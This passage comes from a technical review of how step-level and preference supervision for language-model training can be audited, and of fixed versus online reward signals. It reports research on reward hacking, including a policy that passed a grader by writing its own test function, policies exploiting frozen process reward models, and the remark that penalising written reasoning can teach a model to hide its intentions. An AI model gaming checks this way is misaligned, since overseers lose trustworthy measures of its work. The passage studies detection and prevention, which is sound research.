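A stored rating can be hard to dispute if nobody knows what it is based on. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, break each judgement into smaller ones. Their labels also apply to whole responses, in this case answers to requests that may or may not be harmful. Llama-3.3-70B classifies the topic of each prompt and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn these attributes into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response is better:

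1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

One pair comes from a request for examples of boring and entertaining advertisements by lawyers. The first response gives examples and the second declines. The stored topic is "benign", so one rule classifies the first response as helpful compliance and another classifies the second as an unjustified refusal. Helpful compliance ranks higher, so the first response is preferred. Someone who disagrees can identify the topic, the refusal attribute, a rule or the ranking as the problem, change it and recompute the preference.

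From the stored attributes, Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 labels in their training set without another model call. They also used a logic solver to confirm that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts on the same attributes. These checks show that the labels follow from the attributes and rules, but not that the attributes are correct. Several other audits tested the attributes themselves:

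- **Consistency.** In an earlier version, the model classified the prompt again with each response. In 291 of 481 pairs, it gave the same prompt two different classifications. Classifying each prompt only once, without a response, reversed 65 labels and left 16 pairs with no label.
- **Agreement with people.** Six people classified 200 prompts. On the question about step-by-step instructions, the model found all 30 prompts that most of the raters had marked yes, but also marked 43 others.
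- **Missing labels.** The model gave valid output for 96% of those 200 prompts. All eight failures were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, where the model sometimes offered support or refused to continue instead of classifying the prompt.
- **Choice of model.** Using prompt attributes from GLM-4.5-Air reversed 46 of the 465 labels, and using those from Mistral Large reversed 40.

Stored rules also let an auditor work out which errors would change a label. The comparison with people found 43 false positives for this attribute and no false negatives. However, changing the attribute from yes to no in the training set would reverse only 2 of the 109 labels concerned. In 105 of those cases the model had also recorded that the prompt asks for a specific method, and under the rules either attribute is enough. Changing the attribute from no to yes would reverse 93 of 356 labels, so an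 auditor with limited time should look for false negatives first.

Lyu and Rahmani kept the model's outputs as well as its instructions and settings, because rerunning a model may not produce identical text. A frozen dataset needs the same records.

### A record for one step

The same approach could work for reasoning steps. This is what a record might contain for the faulty subtraction in the pens solution:

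| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Pens problem, solution 1, with the name and version of the model that wrote it |
| Earlier steps | 12 × £3 = £36; 25% of £36 = £9 |
| Step | £36 − £9 = £25 |
| Monte Carlo result | 1 of 8 continuations reached £29, with all eight texts stored |
| Attributes | Uses the right quantities: yes. Arithmetic is correct: no |
| Rule | A step is incorrect if either attribute is "no" or an earlier step is incorrect |
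| Label | Incorrect |
| Previous label | Correct, because one successful continuation was enough |
| Checked by | A calculator for the arithmetic, a language model for the quantities |
| Use in training | Rejected step, paired with "£36 − £9 = £27" |

An auditor can redo the subtraction, open the one successful continuation and see that it repaired the mistake. The labelling rule caused the error, so every label that relied on a single successful continuation is worth checking. The auditor can also change the rule and recompute every label in the file without another model call. For example, the final step, "£25 + £2 = £27", is labelled incorrect only because an earlier step is. If the rule no longer carried errors forward, the step would be labelled correct.

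The arithmetic attribute is more reliable than the other, because a calculator can check arithmetic, but deciding whether a step uses the right quantities takes judgement. The solution that takes 25% off £38 contains no arithmetic error, so its label depends on whether the language model identifies that the discount applies only to the pens. If the model fails to, the label will be wrong even though the record is complete and reproducible.

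### Auditing the signal and auditing its effect

Auditing a signal means checking whether its labels are correct and come from the stated source. What a model learns from those labels has to be tested separately, because a dataset that passes this check can still change the model in unexpected ways.

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on the same 465 pairs under the original and the revised labels, using five seeds for each. They measured how often the resulting models refused 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

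| Training labels | Refused safe prompts | Refused toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Original | 43.8% | 84.7% |
| Revised, one classification per prompt | 40.8% | 85.0% |

Reversing 65 labels (14% of the total) lowered refusals of safe prompts by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.8 to 4.2) and made no detectable difference to refusals of toxic prompts. This doesn't prove that the revised labels are more accurate, since the safe prompts test only one result of the change.

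The last column is harder to predict from the labels. In the revised set, 90 pairs favour a justified refusal over a harmful answer and none favour the opposite. Even so, the trained model refused slightly fewer toxic prompts than before, possibly because 375 of the 465 pairs reward answering over refusing. The drop may also be less worrying than it looks, because the test searches for phrases typical of refusals and doesn't check whether the other answers are harmful.

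Stored weights can also have surprising effects, because a larger $\beta$ strengthens an update early in training but weakens it later. An SP²DPO pair with $\beta = 0.3$ starts with ten times the gradient factor of a pair with $\beta = 0.03$, but its factor is only about a fourteenth of the other pair's once the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair differ by 20. An auditor can read both values of $\beta$ in the file, but can't tell from them how much each pair will count later in training.

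Even the choice of examples can influence a model. *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that when a curator chose between nearly identical images, its choices shifted the trained model towards the curator's preferences, although the source photographs and human-written captions stayed the same. An audit of step labels should therefore also cover the solutions that a filter removed. A few researchers are testing whether an auditor can predict such effects from the data alone. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), an AI auditor reads a fine-tuning dataset and predicts what hidden behaviour it will produce. A grader then compares the predictions with the known behaviour, and can also use the trained model's responses.

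Offline training makes effects easier to test because a developer can change some labels and keep everything else the same. In an online run, changing the scores also changes the policy, which then generates different solutions, so two runs soon have different training data. However, fixed data isn't enough for a fair test. The OXRL runs that were supposed to use different seeds also had fixed data, but a bug made them identical.

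### Checks during an online run

An online run can log its scores as well. The illustrative online run in the cost comparison would produce 256,000 step scores, compared with 320,000 labels in the offline example. Each entry could hold the same information as the pens record, plus the policy and scorer versions. But the program normally uses a score in an update soon after producing it. If an auditor finds a faulty score the next day, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint but can't prevent the original update.

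Checks can act sooner if they are part of the training program. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GRPO on whole solutions. A check that takes little compute, such as a set of tests, scores every solution, but the policy can learn to pass it without solving the problem. A stricter check catches these hacks, but the program's budget lets it recheck only some of the solutions that passed. The program must also set the reward for a hack it catches.

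In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 16 LeetCode programming problems per update. It could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader would run. A solution that passed the low-compute check earned 3.5 and one that failed earned 0.5. Suppose four solutions in a group are hacks and the other twelve fail. The hacks have an advantage of +1.68 and the failures have one of −0.56. If the program detects all four hacks and gives them 0.5, every reward is equal and the group has no effect on the update. If it gives them −2.5 instead, all the advantages change sign and the update makes the hacks less likely.

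Which groups the program checks also matters. If $k$ of the $K$ solutions in a group pass and the rest get the same failing reward, the advantage of an uncaught hack is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

With $K = 16$ solutions per group, a hack that passes gets a normalised advantage of 3.75 if it is the only solution to pass, and 0.56 if twelve solutions pass. Li and colleagues therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first. Each experiment ran for 40 more updates, starting from a policy that cheated in about a quarter of its solutions.

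| Solutions checked | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third of passes, chosen individually at random | −2.5 | 46–56% |
| A third of passes, in random groups | −2.5 | 36–52% |
| A third of passes, starting with the groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | Close to 0% |
| All passes in the eight groups with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46% |
| All passes in the eight groups with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
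| All passes | 0.5 | 1–21% |

Checks barely helped unless they were both well chosen and combined with the penalty. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first also took about half as many strict checks as choosing groups at random, because the budget was a share of all passes and there were fewer passes once the hacks disappeared. Hacking still fell below 0.3% with a budget of a fifth of passes, but with a tenth it stayed at 40% and 45% in two runs. In a single run, a stronger correction to the advantages made the one-tenth budget work.

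In a second environment, Countdown-Code, a program that checked every pass and one that checked 28% as many solutions reached similar accuracy on new problems. They differed by at most about two points in each of three seeds.

These checks serve a different purpose from a random sample of stored labels. In the first five updates, 55–63% of the passes that Li and colleagues' method checked were hacks, compared with 44–46% when the program chose groups at random. The method finds more hacks per check, but using its hack rate as an estimate would overstate how common hacks are. A developer who also wants the overall rate needs a separate random sample.

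Li and colleagues also tried to predict the effect of each auditing rule before training. They took about 1,000 problems at the starting checkpoint and added up the advantages that the rule would leave on hacks:

$$J = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i \in \text{hacks}} A_i$$

A negative $J$ means that the first update should discourage hacking. The sign of $J$ correctly predicted whether hacking would die out in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions were recorded beforehand. The size of $J$ was less informative. One rule gave a more negative $J$ than checking the groups with the fewest passes first, but ended with more hacking (48% against 31%).

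The experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and began after hacking had appeared, so they don't show whether it would return in a longer run. Their results also depend on the strict check being reliable. If it has gaps, the policy may learn to exploit those instead, much as penalties on written reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions.

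## What is lost when the signal does not follow the model?

As training changes the policy, a fixed step signal can go out of date in three ways. Some labels describe mistakes the policy no longer makes, its new mistakes have no labels, and success rates measured on an older model are inaccurate estimates of how much a step helps the current one.

Suppose the file contains a pair that prefers "£36 − £9 = £27" to "£36 − £9 = £25", and the reference model gives these steps probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. After some training, the policy gives them 0.95 and 0.001. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.59, and the pair still has 71% of its original weight in the DPO update. The policy now makes this mistake once in a thousand attempts, so most of the compute used on the pair is wasted.

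A missing label can do more harm. If no stored solution reaches £28.50 by adding the delivery charge before the discount, no term in the loss directly lowers the probability of that mistake. Training can raise it, because the probability taken from the £25 step moves to other steps, which can include this one.

These two problems affect every kind of fixed label. Outdated success rates are a problem only for labels that depend on a particular model, such as Monte Carlo labels, and not for correctness labels.

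### Two parts of a PRM's error

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error of a PRM trained on success rates into two parts. Let $\pi_1$ be the model that wrote the continuations for the labels, $\pi_2$ the model whose steps the PRM now scores, and $q^{\pi}$ the probability that model $\pi$ reaches the right answer from a given prefix. If $r$ is the PRM's score, then

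$$r - q^{\pi_2} = \underbrace{(r - q^{\pi_1})}_{\text{PRM uncertainty}} + \underbrace{(q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})}_{\text{policy uncertainty}}$$

PRM uncertainty is the PRM's error in predicting the success rate of the model used to produce its labels. Policy uncertainty is the difference between that model's true success rate and the policy's. The table applies the formula to the earlier example in which the policy learned to subtract, using invented PRM scores.

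| Prefix ends with | PRM score | Old success rate | New success rate | PRM uncertainty | Policy uncertainty | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × £3 = £36 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 0.75 | +0.025 | −0.375 | −0.35 |
| 25% of £36 = £9 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.05 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| then £36 − £9 = £27 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| or £36 − £9 = £25 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

More data from the old model can only reduce the PRM's uncertainty. Even a PRM that predicted the old success rates perfectly would score the discount step 0.5 too low for the new policy. A test set labelled with the old model wouldn't reveal this error, because its labels would be out of date in the same way.

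The PRM's score rises by 0.40 when the policy subtracts correctly, although the new policy's chance of success doesn't change. This happens because the policy uncertainty is large before the subtraction and zero after it. Comparisons between steps would still be right if every score were too low by the same amount.

Qiao and colleagues tested the opposite mismatch, using a PRM to score the steps of a weak 2-billion-parameter model that solves visual problems. They measured the model's success rates by sampling 16 continuations per prefix. The PRM's scores were too high on average, especially on a type of problem absent from its training data. Their remedy combines several PRMs and gives more weight to those with lower scores. This suits PRMs that overestimate a weak model, but a policy usually improves during training, so labels from an early copy are more likely to be too low. Favouring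 low scores would then increase the error. The experiments also used the PRM to guide a finished model rather than to train one.

### When old success rates still work

Outdated success rates don't always lead to the wrong policy. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any fixed model $\mu$ can serve as step rewards. Over a solution of $T$ steps, these changes in the success rate add up to

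$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A^\mu(s_t) = \mathbb{1}[\text{final answer correct}] - V^\mu(x)$$

where $V^\mu(x)$ is the model's success rate from the question alone. All the success rates in between cancel. With the early advantages from the pens problem, the correct solution totals 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 and the faulty one 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375. The difference is 1, the same as with a final-answer reward. A policy that maximises the total of the old advantages therefore also maximises accuracy, however much it has changed.

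Raw success rates don't cancel in this way. Over the four steps, they sum to 2.875 for the correct solution and 0.875 for the faulty one. But if the faulty solution restated the discount ten more times, and each restatement left the success rate at 0.5, its total would be 5.875.

The guarantee requires the estimated advantages to be accurate on the kinds of solution the new policy writes, which stored labels may not cover. It also requires adding up the advantages over whole solutions, so it doesn't apply to step-level DPO, which compares one step at a time. The theorem identifies the best policy but not how quickly training reaches it. Up-to-date advantages may still be better at directing credit to steps where the policy has something left to learn.

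### Se-DPO: fixed and changing token weights

The most direct test of a fixed signal against a changing one comes from Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*. They kept the preference pairs fixed and changed how much each token counted. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\sum_t c_t^w\, \hat r_t^w - \sum_t c_t^l\, \hat r_t^l\right), \qquad \hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

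where $c_t$ is the weight of token $t$, and $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and rejected responses. Plain DPO is the case where every weight is 1.

To choose the weights, Zhao and colleagues treat each $\hat r_t$ as a noisy estimate of a token's true reward $r_t^*$. If the noise in different tokens is independent and has variance $\sigma_t^2$, the weights that give the least noisy margin for a fixed amount of signal are

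$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

The signal and the noise are both unknown, so the method uses the current size of $\hat r_t$ as a proxy for the signal and the reference model's entropy as a proxy for the noise. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, and here it had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured variance. A very small neural network turns the two inputs into a weight, and the method rescales the weights to average 1 within each response. The network trains alongside the policy after a warm-up with plain DPO, which takes about 4% of training.

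The comparison method, Static-Credit, computes the weights once at the end of the warm-up and then freezes them. In a separate run, Zhao and colleagues tracked the weights that Se-DPO learned for a fixed set of responses. Only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

Some of that movement probably came from the small network learning its task rather than from changes in the policy. The size of $\hat r_t$ doesn't depend on that network, and the top fifth by that measure overlapped by 56% in a plain DPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Changes in the policy alone may therefore make weights go out of date more slowly than one would infer from the 33.6%.

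The main experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 pairs of its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Two preference models, PairRM and ArmoRM, each labelled a set of pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are percentage win rates against versions of GPT-4, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10. Each cell gives the result with PairRM labels first, then with ArmoRM labels.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
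|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 41.7 / 40.8 | 30.4 / 36.2 | 8.0 / 8.2 |
| Static-Credit | 42.3 / 41.2 | 31.2 / 38.3 | 8.0 / 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 47.2 / 50.6 | 42.6 / 43.3 | 7.4 / 6.9 |

On AlpacaEval 2, changing weights scored 4.9 and 9.4 points higher than frozen ones, while frozen weights scored only 0.6 and 0.4 points higher than plain DPO. Longer answers explain little of the gain. With ArmoRM labels, Se-DPO's answers were 21% longer than DPO's, but it still led by 9.2 points after adjusting for length. Se-DPO also adds little training time, taking 103.7 minutes to train a 3-billion-parameter model compared with 97.1 for DPO.

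The result reverses on MT-Bench, where Se-DPO scored 0.6 and 1.2 points below Static-Credit. With PairRM labels, it scored lowest in maths (3.9), reasoning (4.5) and coding (4.6), compared with 9.6 in writing. Without the same breakdown for the other methods, it isn't clear whether changing weights harmed reasoning or the model was already weak there. Either way, the large gains on chat benchmarks don't show that reasoning improved.

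Static-Credit is also a weak version of a fixed signal. It freezes the weights at the end of the warm-up, when the implicit rewards are still small and the network that calibrates the weights hasn't been trained. The weights were therefore probably poor from the start, as well as out of date later. Reusing the weights from a finished run in a new one would be a stronger baseline.

The timing of the weights had irregular effects in a 3-billion-parameter model. Arena-Hard scores were 22.1 with no warm-up, 28.8 with a 4% warm-up, 22.8 with 20% and 25.2 with 50%. If freshness alone mattered, a 50% warm-up should not score higher than a 20% one. Differences of a few points may be variation between runs.

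For step supervision, the experiment supports only the conclusion that weights derived from the policy's own state can go out of date within a single run. This applies to an offline schedule that stores weights from an early checkpoint. It applies less clearly to Full-Step-DPO, whose weights come from a separate PRM's scores, and it has no bearing on whether a correctness label is true. The experiment also used training pairs of whole chat responses without step labels. A developer could add up token weights within a step, but nobody has shown that this would improve reasoning.

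### SamS: choosing among fixed pairs

A program can also respond to the policy by choosing which stored pairs to train on, as SamS does. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Adaptive Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*. When they tracked 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps, the pairs with the highest loss at one point often did not have the highest loss later, so a ranking from easy to hard made before training would have become inaccurate.

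SamS takes each batch of 64 pairs and trains the policy on 32 of them. A small network, the scheduler, uses the policy's hidden states to predict how useful each pair would be. The scheduler is trained on the change in average DPO loss from one batch to the next and on a score for each pair. This score is higher for pairs that the policy already separates by a wide margin, and for pairs to whose preferred response it still assigns a low probability.

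These are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, adjusted for answer length. "v0.2" marks a second experimental setting.

| Model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, random half | SamS, chosen half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 26.8 | 25.2 | 33.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.3 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, v0.2 | 48.2 | 46.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, v0.2 | 70.4 | 66.1 | 70.8 |

SamS beat training on a random half of the pairs by 4.7 to 8.4 points, and DPO on all the pairs by 0.4 to 6.8 points. It took about as long to run as DPO on all the pairs, but its peak GPU memory was 18% lower because only half the pairs went through the backward pass.

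The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from following the policy, because Huang and colleagues did not test training on a good half of the data chosen once at the start, the equivalent of Static-Credit. Some of the benefit probably came from avoiding wrong labels, which are wrong at every stage of training. When the team reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset of human preferences, DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 64% to 58%, while accuracy with SamS fell from about 67% to 64%.

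SamS and Se-DPO can both reduce the effort devoted to a subtraction error the policy no longer makes, but neither can label the £28.50 solution.

### Coverage

The theory of coverage deals with missing labels. Coverage is a measure of how well a dataset represents the responses that a policy might write. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider data written by the reference model and define coverage by the largest ratio

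$$C = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If $C$ is large, the policy often produces responses that the dataset rarely or never contains. Global coverage requires an upper bound on $C$ that holds for every possible policy, while local coverage requires one only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

Song and colleagues compare DPO with online training that uses a reward model fitted to the same pairs and a KL penalty measured on new samples. If $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the dataset, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

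$$C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ for online training}$$

$C_{\mathrm{local}}$ is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{global}}$ and can be much smaller. They also prove that DPO has no guarantee at all without global coverage.

The proof uses three possible responses, one of which the reference model never generates. In the pens problem, suppose the dataset contains solutions with the answers £29 and £27, but none with £28.50. The best policy would generate the £29 solution 90% of the time and the £27 solution 10% of the time. Suppose also that DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.01 for both. With $\beta = 0.1$, this multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, so they fall to about 81% and 9%. The remaining 10% can all go to the £28.50 solution.

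The DPO loss is the same for both policies because it depends on the ratio between the two labelled solutions, which is still 9 to 1. In online training, the policy would sometimes write the £28.50 solution, and the KL penalty would discourage it because the reference model never writes it. Step-level DPO has the same gap. After the discount step, lowering the probability of "£36 − £9 = £25" may raise the probability of "£36 − £9 = £26".

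A real language model gives every response some probability, so the ratio is finite, though it can be enormous. Online training isn't completely safe either, because a policy can stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model and still make some responses far more probable. The theorem also assumes only that the reward model's scores are bounded, so online training could still favour the answer £28.50 if the reward model gave it a high score.

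Sampling new responses from the current policy can help even without new preference labels. HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, adds a KL penalty to DPO, measured on the current policy's responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. On GSM8K, however, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 73.8% with HyPO and 73.6% with DPO, both below the 74.9% it had scored before this training. The preference pairs in that experiment were general chat data, so a large gain in maths was perhaps unlikely.

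### Why does online training do better?

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether coverage fully explains the gap, in which case DPO should do as well as online training when it gets the same responses. They compared online and offline methods with the same loss on four datasets of whole responses. Online training generally gave better results for the same KL divergence from the starting model. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement. The online method labelled new responses with a smaller preference model, trained on the same pairs as the offline policy. The comparison did not equalise compute.

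A follow-up experiment trained a new policy on every response and label from the online run, in shuffled order. The shuffled data had the same coverage as the online run, but on three of the four datasets it barely improved on ordinary offline training. On the fourth, Chat Arena, it came close to the online result. Without the shuffling, training would have repeated the online run step by step, so the difference came entirely from the order. In the original order, each response came from the policy that was about to learn from it.

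A small amount of shuffling did not reduce performance, but more shuffling did. Slightly old data therefore seems safe to train on, which matters for systems that generate the next batch while training on the last one.

Tang and colleagues found that offline training on better responses improved the starting model only slightly. They took pairs of responses from the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled them with the 11-billion-parameter preference model. Responses similar to the starting model's own worked better. Similarly, in Step-DPO, Lai and colleagues found that a model learned more from corrected steps it had written itself than from GPT-4's.

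The online method's smaller preference model was also fixed. Like PRIME's frozen PRM, it became less accurate on new responses as the policy moved away from the original data.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to ICLR 2026, gives a different explanation for the online advantage. It proves that online and offline training have the same best policies, whatever the coverage, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and both are optimised exactly. In practice, though, online DPO had a win rate of 56.1% and offline DPO 49.7% on a summarisation task with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the same number of updates and the same human preferences. The proposed reason is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn more from the same pairs than a policy can. This seems plausible for reasoning steps too, since checking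 a subtraction is easier than solving the whole problem.

### When online training fails as well

New samples help only if they sometimes contain something worth learning. Xie, Foster and colleagues prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024), using a problem with only two possible responses. The reference model almost never writes the better one. Online DPO samples both responses in each pair from the current policy, so it may go a very long time without comparing the better response with the worse one.

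For $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best possible objective for as many as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. With $\beta = 0.02$, that is about 260 rounds, and with $\beta = 0.01$ about 134,000. The same argument applies to offline DPO and to DPO in rounds. The cause is a lack of exploration rather than old data, because every sample here comes from the latest policy.

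If a policy always leaves out the delivery charge in the pens problem, all its new solutions will be wrong, and a final-answer check will give them the same reward. A stored solution from a person or another model could supply the missing step. This is one advantage a fixed dataset can have over online training, although it may be hard to train the policy on steps it would rarely write itself.

Xie and colleagues address the problem by adding a term to the online DPO loss. The term lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference model, which makes the policy more likely to generate others. Under certain conditions, their method, XPO, finds a nearly optimal policy without the exponential delay, even if the reference model has poor coverage. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other versions of DPO with much less preference data.

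### Are step labels needed at all?

A check of the final answer doesn't go out of date as the policy changes. If outcome labels contained nearly as much information as step labels, a developer could avoid much of the problem by using them instead. Jia and colleagues show that, in theory, the difference can be fairly small. Their method starts from solutions that have only a total reward and fits a reward to each step so that the steps add up to the total. With $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each, the error in estimating a new policy's average reward is at most of order

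$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}}{n}}$$

apart from a logarithmic term. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a given state and how often the dataset does. As the policy moves away from the data, $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ grows, and a fourfold increase means that the same guarantee needs four times as many solutions. Learning from step labels also depends on this coverage, so outcome labels need more data only by some power of $H$.

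This result is less reassuring for language models. In a maze, many routes lead to the same square, so data from one route can help with another. In a written solution, the state includes everything written so far, so two solutions that diverge never return to the same state. If a new policy makes each of 20 steps 1.5 times as probable as it was in the dataset, the whole solution becomes about 3,300 times as probable. Step labels have the same problem, so the theorem shows that the two kinds of label are comparable, but not that either is sufficient.

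Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how many extra solutions are needed with outcome labels. They assume that each of a solution's $H$ steps has a reward between 0 and 1, and aim to come within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible total. With good coverage, offline training on outcome labels needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ solutions. The corresponding lower bound with step labels is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so outcome labels add a factor of $H$. For 20-step solutions, that could mean 20 times as many solutions. The total number of labels would be about the same, however, because each solution with step labels needs 20 of them. A similar result holds when the labels are preferences between whole solutions.

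These results assume that a solution's value is the sum of its step rewards, but in mathematics one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. Ren and Xie prove that outcome labels can be far less efficient than step labels when every step has to succeed. Suppose each step has one right and one wrong option, and the options in the dataset's solutions were chosen at random. Almost every solution fails, and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. For 20 steps, their bound implies that offline training needs at least 260,000 solutions to come within 1/8 of the best success rate. With step labels, a single solution would be enough, because each label shows which of the two options is right.

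A language model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps correctly in about 12% of its attempts, which provides plenty of successes for training with outcome labels. At 50% per step, it would succeed about once in a million attempts. Step labels should therefore matter most on problems that the model almost never solves. Monte Carlo labels are also least informative on these problems, because nearly all the continuations fail.

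## What goes wrong when the signal is computed during training?

An online signal can score mistakes that no stored label covers, but the policy can also exploit it. If the scorer stays frozen, the policy can learn to write text that the scorer overrates. If the scorer is updated during training, a poor update can leave it unable to tell right solutions from wrong ones. And because the score depends on what the model writes, training can change the writing without changing the behaviour behind it.

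### A frozen PRM and a moving policy

A clear example of the first problem comes from Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*. The method, AgentPRM, trains agents to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A step is one turn, and the agent has 30 turns per task. The policy attempts each task several times, and the program labels an action with the average result of the attempts that included it:

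$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(s,a)|} \sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{G}(s,a)} R(\tau)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}(s,a)$ is the set of attempts in which the agent took action $a$ after history $s$, and $R(\tau)$ is the discounted reward that attempt $\tau$ earned from then on. This Monte Carlo label needs no extra continuations, but if only one attempt took action $a$ after $s$, the label is just that attempt's result.

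Choudhury trained a 3-billion-parameter PRM on 10,000 attempts, froze it, and used it to train a policy of the same size with online DPO. After 400 updates, the policy's success rate began to fall, dropping from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's scores on validation tasks kept rising.

Choudhury gives two possible causes. The policy may have moved too far from the attempts the PRM was trained on, or the PRM may have been trained on too few attempts. The experiment was meant to isolate the second cause, but the two are related, because a PRM trained on little data has less evidence for judging anything new the policy does.

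The PRM's scores did not show the decline. Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to see whether together they could detect the problem, but all their scores rose. Only the real success rate showed the decline, and measuring that rate requires a reliable check of the outcome.

Retraining the PRM on the latest policy's attempts helped. Over three rounds, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%. Within each round, success levelled off as the policy began to exploit the current PRM. A KL penalty kept the policy close to the previous round's policy, because the PRM had been trained on that policy's attempts.

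### Why overrated steps do the most damage

PRMs tend to accept too many incorrect steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps on the PRMBench test but rejected only 30.7% of incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to training data such as PRM800K, in which most step labels are positive. To reduce the bias, they trained the PRM to rank a correct step above a plausible incorrect one after the same prefix, which lowered the share of incorrect steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%.

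When a PRM wrongly accepts a bad step, the policy learns the mistake, whereas wrongly rejecting a good step mainly slows learning. The best policy under a KL penalty weights each step by $e^{r/\beta}$, so with $\beta = 0.1$, scoring a wrong step 0.5 too high makes it about 148 times as probable as it should be relative to the alternatives.

Extra samples don't remove this kind of error. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's solutions are right, and a scorer accepts all of them along with a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. If the program picks an accepted solution at random, its chance of being right approaches

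$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

as the number of samples grows. With $p = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the limit is 62.5%. If the scorer instead rejected some right solutions but no wrong ones, the limit would be 100%.

### Sums and minimums

How the program combines the step scores also affects how easily a policy can exploit them. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs is the usual practice of summing the scores from each step to the end of the solution. A solution can then get a higher total just by including more steps that score well.

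Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score instead. This matches how developers often use a PRM to choose among finished solutions. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the return for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share responsibility for it, and later steps get nothing. In practice, PURE uses a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight and then adds them up as before:

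$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. The table shows both rules applied to the pens problem, with $T = 0.1$. The correct solution scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and the faulty one scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10. In the last row, the policy adds two harmless remarks to the faulty solution, such as "The discount applies to the pens", and each scores 0.90.

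| Solution | Sum of scores | PURE |
|---|---|---|
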